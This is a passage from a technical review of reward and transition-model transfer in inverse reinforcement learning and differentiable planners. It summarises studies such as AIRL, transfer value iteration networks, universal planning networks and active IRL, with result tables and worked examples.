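In these planners, one large network supplies the rewards and sometimes part of the transitions. Herman and colleagues instead transferred two reward weights and 45 transition parameters, which are much easier to inspect. They applied the values from their first satellite photograph to a second one without retraining. The program took the brightness and terrain of each square from the new image and ran soft value iteration again to find a policy for the new map.

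They measured the probability this policy assigned to the choices of a simulated agent that planned on the new map with the true reward and dynamics. The joint fit again did better than the two alternatives, but the advantage was statistically significant only when the original training set had more than about 12 demonstrations, compared with more than three on the first map. A likely reason is that the second map made the agent rely on parts of the model that a small set of demonstrations had barely covered.

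Herman and colleagues plausibly attribute the better predictions to a more accurate transition model. The alternatives estimated transitions by counting outcomes, which works poorly in a forest that the expert avoided. The errors may not matter on the first map, where the route avoids the forest anyway. But if trees stand between the start and the goal on the second map, the planner needs accurate transition estimates for the forest to compute whether a shortcut is worth the risk.

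The test favoured the method because the second map had the same two kinds of terrain with the same chances of slipping, and because the method correctly assumed that the agent knew those chances. It also tested the reward and transition model as a pair, so a small error in one could have offset an error in the other on both maps, although having only two reward weights limits how much this could happen.

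### New goals

Most of these planners handle a new goal position no worse than a new wall, because the goal's position is part of the input image and the reward network gives the goal a high reward wherever it appears. In most of the map tests above, both the walls and the goal were new.

A new goal is a bigger change than a new map. Suppose an engineer has trained a value iteration network to reach a green flag, and now wants it to collect a red flag worth 1 or a blue one worth 0.5, whichever is better after counting the distance. The learned reward map contains the wall penalties as well as the old goal, so replacing it with one that has 1 at the red flag, 0.5 at the blue flag and 0 everywhere else removes those penalties. Without them, the planner will lead the agent into walls, because the kernels never represented walls. The engineer would have to copy the penalties into the new reward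 map or retrain the reward network.

CALVIN and MVProp should be better suited to a change of reward, since both can represent walls separately from the reward. Their experiments moved a familiar type of goal to new positions but did not replace the reward, so this advantage has not been tested.

The two reinforcement learning studies below give more direct evidence on new rewards. They show what an agent can gain by keeping its knowledge of the environment when its reward changes, but they serve only as a comparison because neither trains a model through a differentiable planner.

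#### Learning dynamics and reward separately

*Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Satija and Pineau, 2018) proposes training two modules. The dynamics module learns from random actions, without reward. It encodes each state as a vector, predicts the next vector after an action, and predicts which action led from one state to another. The second module then learns a task from these vectors. Zhang, Satija and Pineau call it the reward module, but it contains a policy and a value function. When the reward changes, they keep the dynamics module and retrain only the reward module.

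They tested this on simulated bodies by reversing the sign of the reward, so an agent that had earned points for moving forwards now earned them for moving backwards. Scores are reported on the original scale, so more negative is better. A simple swimming body scored −86.3 with the reused module. A3C, a standard reinforcement learning method, scored −4.6 from scratch and 0.6 when it started from a policy for the old reward. A four-legged body scored −908 with the reused module, while neither version of A3C got below −12.

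The swimming result is better evidence of transfer than the more dramatic four-legged one. The two methods had scored fairly close together on the original swimming task, at 68 and 55, so the gap after the change probably reflects transfer. On the original four-legged task, A3C had scored only 24 against the other method's 508, so it had hardly learned to walk. The original reward also subtracts points for effort and for hard contact with the ground, so the reversed reward adds points for both, and some of the −908 may have come from thrashing about.

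In these tests, Zhang and colleagues reused a state representation but did not plan with the learned transitions. They did plan with them in another test, in a maze with fixed walls. They trained the dynamics module on random movement, then set two new tasks, one with its goal in a different room from the training goals. They kept the dynamics module fixed, trained a new reward module, and chose each action by searching three moves ahead. The agent learned both tasks much faster than A3C did. This is the most straightforward case of reusing a transition model for a new goal, though the maze was only 10 by 10 squares.

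#### When a learned model helps with a new reward

In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) asked which parts of an agent are worth transferring. They used a version of MuZero with an added loss for predicting the next hidden state.

The agent first explored without a task. It earned a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, identified by how badly one network predicted the output of another, fixed network. The researchers then gave the agent a real task and continued training everything they had kept. For comparison, they used a model-free agent, which learns values without a transition model, in one or both stages.

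Their main test was Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, such as collecting materials and making tools. The game generates a new world for every episode. Agents explored for 150 million steps and then had one million steps with the task reward. Difficult achievements count for more in the score. The final column shows the ordinary reward.

| Exploration stage | Task stage | Score | Reward |
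|---|---|---|---|
| With a model | With a model | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| With a model | Model-free | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Model-free | With a model | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Model-free | Model-free | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| None | With a model | 4.4 | 8.5 |

The agent that skipped exploration had far less experience of the game, so its low score doesn't isolate the value of a model. The first two rows are a fairer comparison because both agents explored in the same way. The second agent had to discard its transition model before learning the task, and it scored about half as high.

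Walker and colleagues also reset one part at a time. Performance fell when they reset the transition model, and fell further when they reset the policy that guides the search. Resetting the old reward and value predictions made no difference, presumably because they concerned novelty and not survival. The policy's importance fits with He and colleagues' finding that MuZero's model is least accurate for unfamiliar behaviour. A new goal requires new behaviour, so a policy that keeps the search close to what the agent has already explored should help.

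The benefit was smaller in the other two environments. One was a simulated desk where a robot arm had nine tasks with the same objects as before. Exploring with a model sped up learning there, especially on tasks with several steps, such as lifting a ball, but an agent trained from scratch eventually did just as well. In the other environment, the arm was the same but the tasks involved new objects. The agent had only a small lead over one trained from scratch, and lost it after about 20 million of the 85 million frames. Walker and colleagues suspect that knowing how the arm moved was not enough when the objects were unfamiliar.

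## Transfer to changed dynamics and to other agents

A planner can keep using its transition model on a new map because actions still have the same effects. Transfer is harder when those effects change, as when a robot loses the use of a leg or an agent with a different body takes over. The old transition model is then wrong, so transfer depends mainly on whether the reward function still applies.

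Of the methods below, only transfer value iteration networks and universal planning networks learn by backpropagating through a planner. The others learn rewards differently, but their results are still relevant because a reward has the same ambiguities however it is learned.

### Rewards that contain the old dynamics

Potential-based shaping adds a term to the reward that doesn't change the best policy:

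$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. The agent's gain on entering a state cancels its loss on leaving, so the discounted total changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever route it takes. This is true under any dynamics, as long as the reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain what goes wrong when the reward depends only on the state and action. If $T(s,a)$ is the next state under the old dynamics, the shaped reward is

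$$\hat r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\Phi(T(s,a))-\Phi(s).$$

The old dynamics are now part of the reward. If the dynamics change to $T'$, the agent moves to $T'(s,a)$ but still receives the potential of $T(s,a)$, so the potential terms no longer cancel.

On the three-by-three grid, let $\Phi$ be the value of each square, with $\gamma=0.9$. Every move on a shortest route then has a shaped reward of 0, and every other move has a penalty. At the start, for example, "up" has a reward of $0.9\times0.81-0.729=0$ and "down" has a reward of −0.073. Suppose someone swaps the up and down controls. The agent can reach the goal only by pressing "down" at least twice, and each press carries a penalty. Pressing "up" against the bottom edge has a reward of 0, so an agent that maximises this reward never reaches the goal.

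### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), tries to keep shaping out of the reward. It trains a policy by trial and error, alongside a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability that a move came from the expert rather than the policy:

$$D(s,a,s')=\sigma\big(f(s,a,s')-\log\pi(a|s)\big),\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

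Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, as in the risky choice. In each round, the policy collects new routes and the discriminator learns to tell them apart from the expert's. The policy then trains on the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which equals $f-\log\pi$. Training ends when the discriminator does no better than chance.

If $f$ could be any function of state and action, it would become the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. That reward fits every transition model, as an earlier section showed, and a new agent trained on it mostly learns to copy the expert's old actions. AIRL therefore makes $g$ depend only on the state, uses $h$ to represent the shaping, and transfers only $g$ to the new environment.

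Fu and colleagues prove that this recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic. The result also requires that chains of links connect all the states, which they don't in the earlier chessboard example, and that the expert is a soft planner that knows the true dynamics. AIRL doesn't learn a transition model, so it can't be used to infer what the expert believed about the dynamics.

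#### Transfer tests

The first test used random environments with 16 states and four actions, where only one state had a reward. The version of AIRL whose learned reward depended only on the state recovered that reward, and a planner that used it under new transition probabilities performed optimally. A version whose reward also depended on the action did only slightly better than random choice.

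In the second test, a simulated point had to get around a wall to reach a goal. The wall had a gap on the left during training and on the right afterwards. State-only AIRL was the only method that consistently reached the goal. The action-dependent rewards encouraged the agent to take its old path, which the wall now blocked.

In the third test, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. An agent trained on the state-only reward learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs. It scored 130 on average, while a policy copied from the intact ant scored −59 and didn't move forwards. The learned reward therefore transferred, but training on the true reward gave 316, so the result was well short of the "near-optimal" behaviour the paper describes.

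The state-only restriction can also lower performance when the dynamics and the agent stay the same. In ordinary imitation of a running "half-cheetah", AIRL scored 892 with the restriction and 1,840 without it.

#### Later criticism

Gleave and colleagues' maze results, described earlier, conflict with the second test, because a new policy trained on a state-only adversarial reward did badly after the wall moved. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite several other studies that found poor transfer, which they attribute to unstable training rather than the AIRL framework. They report that transfer improves significantly when the reward is learned with an algorithm that uses only fresh data from the current policy and the new agent is then trained with one that reuses old data.

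They also consider Fu and colleagues' condition on linked states too idealised. They replace it with the condition that $\mathbf P-I$ has rank $|S|-1$, where $\mathbf P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy, and show that large random matrices almost always meet it. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes cases that meet the old condition but not the new one, where AIRL fails to recover the reward.

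The new condition can't be sufficient. Suppose every action sends the agent to a state chosen at random. The matrix then has the required rank and all the states are linked, but the expert has no reason to prefer any action, so we can't learn from its behaviour which states are valuable. The condition fails because, when outcomes are random, two rewards can fit the behaviour equally well if their potentials have the same average after every action. Cao and colleagues' condition, from the section on identifiability, excludes this case because it compares the effects of different actions.

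*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) extends AIRL by letting the reward depend on actions and basing the potential on empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent can influence what happens next. *oIRL* (2020) extends AIRL by learning separate rewards for longer skills that a policy switches between.

### Reusing a planner with new actions

Shen, Zhuo and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer Value Iteration Networks*, transfer both parts of a value iteration network to an agent with different actions and a different view of the map. They start with a network that has already learned to plan in a source environment, then train a new one in three steps:

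1. A new layer converts the target environment's observations into the form that the old reward network expects, so the new planner can reuse that network.
2. For each action that both agents share, the planner keeps the old kernel $W^a_{\text{pre}}$ fixed and multiplies it by a learned weight, $\theta_a$. For each new action, it learns a kernel from scratch.
3. The planner runs value iteration with all these kernels, and the program backpropagates an imitation loss through the whole plan to adjust the new layer, the weights and the new kernels.

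In the maze experiments, one agent moved in four directions, another in eight, and a third could only drive forwards or turn on the spot. Shen and colleagues trained the new planners on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from the target environment. The table shows success rates for transfer from four directions on 15-by-15 maps to eight directions. "Copied weights" means that training started from the old network's weights but could change them freely.

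| Target map | Training examples | Trained from scratch | Copied weights | Transfer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 by 15 | 1,000 | 81.7% | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| 15 by 15 | 5,000 | 88.7% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| 15 by 15 | 10,000 | 92.3% | 95.5% | 96.7% |
| 28 by 28 | 1,000 | 65.8% | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| 28 by 28 | 5,000 | 72.9% | 80.9% | 84.3% |
| 28 by 28 | 10,000 | 68.0% | 90.4% | 91.8% |

On 15-by-15 maps, the transfer network did slightly better with 1,000 examples than a network trained from scratch with 10,000. But copying the old weights accounts for at least 70% of the gain in every row, so the special treatment of shared actions adds little. On the larger maps, the network trained from scratch did worse with 10,000 examples than with 5,000. Its training was probably unstable, which makes the last row's gain look larger than it should.

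The method also requires a person to specify which actions correspond. When transferring from the driving agent to the four-direction agent, Shen and colleagues matched turning left on the spot with moving east, though these actions have quite different effects. Transfer still raised success on 15-by-15 maps from 73.5% to 93.6% with 5,000 examples. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the reward network, which had already learned to recognise walls and goals.

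These experiments add and remove actions but don't change what a shared action does. Adjusting the weight $\theta_a$ couldn't account for such a change, because it only scales a kernel and doesn't change the kernel's direction. If "up" started moving the agent right, the planner would need a new kernel.

### Rewards for other bodies

Universal planning networks transfer a reward between agents with different bodies, but not the transition model. In *Universal Planning Networks*, Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues (2018) trained an encoder $f_\phi$, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a transition model $g_\theta$, which predicts the next list after an action.

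The planner receives an image of the current scene and one of the goal. It starts with a random sequence of actions, predicts the final state, and measures its distance from the encoded goal. It then updates the actions by gradient descent, usually 40 times, to reduce this distance. An outer imitation loss compares the finished plan with an expert's actions, and the program backpropagates this loss through all 40 updates to train both networks. The encoder therefore learns a representation in which reducing the distance by gradient descent leads to the goal.

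That distance becomes the reward for a new agent:

$$r(o_t,o_g)=-\lVert f_\phi(o_t)-f_\phi(o_g)\rVert^2,$$

where $o_t$ is the current image and $o_g$ the goal image. (In practice, Srinivas and colleagues used a version that is less sensitive to large distances and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1.) The new agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning and doesn't use the old transition model or planner.

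Srinivas and colleagues first tried this on a simulated three-jointed arm that had to reach targets among obstacles, keeping the arm's body the same. Reinforcement learning with the learned reward succeeded about 70% of the time, more often than the expert that supplied the demonstrations.

The learned encoders also supplied rewards for agents with different bodies. One encoder, trained on arms with three and four links, supplied the reward for an arm with five. Another, trained on a point that moved around obstacles, supplied the reward for a four-legged ant with eight joints. In both cases, the new agents succeeded much more often than agents whose rewards came from other encoders, including one trained to reconstruct images and two trained to imitate without planning. They also did better than agents whose reward was based on straight-line distance to the goal, which doesn't account for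 obstacles.

Srinivas and colleagues also used the point's encoder to guide a simulated humanoid, but they redrew the humanoid as a point before giving its image to the encoder, and added a separate reward for staying upright. Without that reward, the humanoid leaned on the walls to keep its balance instead of heading for the goal.

This is good evidence that training through a planner can produce a reward that works for another body. It doesn't show that the transition model transfers, since even during training the three-link and four-link arms shared an encoder but had separate transition models. The learned distance also includes information about obstacles, so it is closer to a value function than to a description of the goal alone. The five-link arm faced the same obstacles as the arms in training. If the obstacles had moved, a distance learned for one fixed layout could have sent the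 arm the wrong way.

### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

Demonstrations from a single environment are often not enough to determine which parts of a reward will transfer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give conditions under which a reward learned from one expert transfers to small changes in dynamics, and one learned from two experts in sufficiently different environments transfers to any change in dynamics. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which environments to choose when demonstrations are hard to collect.

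Their learner has a fixed set of environments with known dynamics. In each round it picks one, watches the expert there, and updates its estimate of the reward. To choose, it computes an information matrix $\mathcal H_P$ for each environment $P$, which measures how much the expert's behaviour there would change if the reward changed slightly. Changes that amount to shaping in that environment have no effect on behaviour, so demonstrations there give no information about them. If $\mathcal H_k$ is the total information after $k$ rounds, the gain from asking for another demonstration in $P$ is

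$$g_k(P)=\big\lVert \mathcal H_k^{\dagger/2}\,\mathcal H_P\,\mathcal H_k^{\dagger/2}\big\rVert_2,$$

where $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. The gain is large when behaviour in $P$ depends on parts of the reward that the learner still knows little about. The learner begins by cycling through all the environments, because it needs a rough reward estimate to compute the gains, and then picks the environment with the largest gain.

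The guarantee concerns how much reward an agent loses by optimising the estimated reward in some environment $P$. With high probability, after $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the loss is at most

$$\tilde{\mathcal O}\!\left(\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm}\right)+\mathcal O\big(g_\perp(P)\,B_\theta^2\big).$$

Here $d_U$ is the number of independent reward parameters that the set of environments can reveal, $d_\star$ also accounts for noise in the demonstrations, and $B_\theta$ limits the size of the parameters. The first term shrinks with more demonstrations and doesn't grow with the number of environments. The second term is zero for environments in the set. For other environments, it measures how much good behaviour depends on parts of the reward that no environment in the set reveals, and more demonstrations can't reduce it.

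Villin and colleagues tested the method in random environments with 20 states and five actions. The learner saw 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments and was then scored by its worst loss across 1,000 new ones. In the "evenly different" sets, every pair of environments differed to a similar degree, while in the "unevenly different" sets, some environments were nearly redundant. The losses below are multiplied by 100.

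| How the learner used the environments | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gain from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Cycling first, then largest gain | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier method for designing environments | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Learning a reward from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |

Choosing environments carefully helps when some are redundant, but otherwise learning from several matters far more than which ones are chosen. In the last two rows, a reward learned in one environment did worse on average in new environments than copying the expert's actions, so reusing such a reward can be risky.

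Surprisingly, in a test with 100 random mazes, the learner often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the other squares are all equally good. The jammed door in the cold-room example is informative for a similar reason. When the person can't leave, their choices show directly how much they dislike trying to leave compared with waiting. In the maze test, picking the largest gain from the start needed only 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100.

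The proof requires the initial cycling phase, but this phase made the results slightly worse in practice. All the experiments used small, finite environments and rewards that were linear in known features. The expert also has to know the dynamics of each new environment. Villin and colleagues suggest that a robotics laboratory could vary the mass or friction of objects, but a human operator can't see friction and may need several attempts to adjust. Their guarantees still hold for an imperfect expert, with an added error proportional to how much reward the expert loses.

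### Learning for a known target environment

Sometimes an engineer knows where the new agent will work and has records of what happens there, but no expert demonstrations. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimating the reward in the source environment and planning with it in the target can be more accurate when the two problems are solved together than when they are solved one after the other.

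Their method represents the source reward through a value function that must satisfy its own planning equation, but a fitting program rarely satisfies that equation exactly. For example, suppose the correct value solves $q=1+0.9q$, which gives $q=10$, but the program stops at 9.5. The two sides then differ by $1+0.9\times9.5-9.5=0.05$. A two-stage method passes the whole error of 0.5 on to the target. Solving the source and target equations jointly has roughly the effect of adding $0.05/(1-0.9)=0.5$, which cancels the error. (This example omits reward normalisation.) Joint solving doesn't correct errors in the estimated transition probabilities, which affect both methods.

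Hao and colleagues prove bounds for both approaches. The bound on the squared error in the target's Q-values shrinks with the square root of the amount of data from each environment. The bound on lost reward shrinks more slowly, with the fourth root, so halving that bound takes 16 times as much data. The source data must also cover the situations that matter in the target. The joint method solves a larger problem, and Hao and colleagues caution that it won't be better on every dataset.

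They tested it on a sepsis treatment simulator with 128 states and eight actions, changing the dynamics, discount factor and temperature between source and target. With 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, the joint method cut the average squared error in state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the lost reward fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. Most of the improved estimates evidently didn't change which treatment the policy chose.

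A larger limit is that Hao and colleagues fix in advance the reward of an anchor action, here giving no treatment. Their guarantees cover errors in estimating and transferring the resulting reward, but not the choice of anchor. As the cold-room example showed, a wrong anchor can fit the source perfectly and still make predictions in the target badly wrong.

### A robot that learns the reward and world model together

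Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, trained real robot arms from demonstrations that included camera images but no actions or rewards. Their system, MPAIL2, learns a transition model by predicting the results of the robot's own movements, and a reward by comparing those movements with the demonstrations. A planner then samples many action sequences and favours those with the highest predicted return, so MPAIL2 does not backpropagate an imitation loss through the planner to the transition model.

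Han and colleagues tested transfer by reversing the direction in which an arm had to push a block or place an object. They started from the weights learned on the first task and continued training. The table compares success rates for the best and last versions saved during training.

| New task | Starting weights | Best version | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | Transferred | 90% | 64% |
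| Pushing | From scratch | 88% | 80% |
| Picking and placing | Transferred | 94% | 47% |
| Picking and placing | From scratch | 53% | 43% |

The transferred system reached its best pushing result in 20 minutes, compared with 50 minutes when training from scratch. However, Han and colleagues picked the best version afterwards by testing each one, which an engineer might not be able to do. By the end of training, the advantage had disappeared for pushing and almost disappeared for picking and placing.

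Planning seems to have made the transfer possible. At its best, a version without the planner succeeded at the new pushing task 14% of the time with transferred weights and 53% when trained from scratch. Since the arm and the physics stayed the same, the study is evidence about transfer to new goals rather than to new dynamics or bodies.

In a side experiment relevant to training world models on task performance, Han and colleagues also trained the encoder on the reward and value losses. Its representation collapsed in four of five runs, and the number of successes fell by more than half. While the representation was collapsed, the learned reward didn't distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own movements.

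### Whether one agent's beliefs apply to another

The studies above don't test whether believed dynamics transfer between agents. The methods of Fu et al., Villin et al. and Hao et al. assume an expert who plans with the true dynamics. Shen et al. imitate shortest paths, and Srinivas et al. discard the transition model when the body changes.

The closest evidence is from the Lunar Lander study, where assistance based on earlier players' apparent beliefs helped later players. For the reasons given above, this result is only weak evidence that the players shared those beliefs.

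Assuming that one person shares another's beliefs can badly distort an estimate of what that person wants. Suppose two people both value the risky prize at 4, but the first believes the chance of winning is 0.5 and the second believes it is 0.8. The second person takes the risk 90% of the time, because the gamble seems worth 3.2. An analyst who assumes the first person's beliefs will infer that the second person values the prize at 6.4, which is 60% too high.

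An experimenter could test whether beliefs about the dynamics carry over between players by fitting them to one player on tasks with known goals, then using them to predict another player's key presses on similar tasks. If the predictions were no better than those of a model that uses the true dynamics, the first player's beliefs would add nothing. Comparing the predictions with ones based on the second player's own earlier games would show how much individual differences matter.
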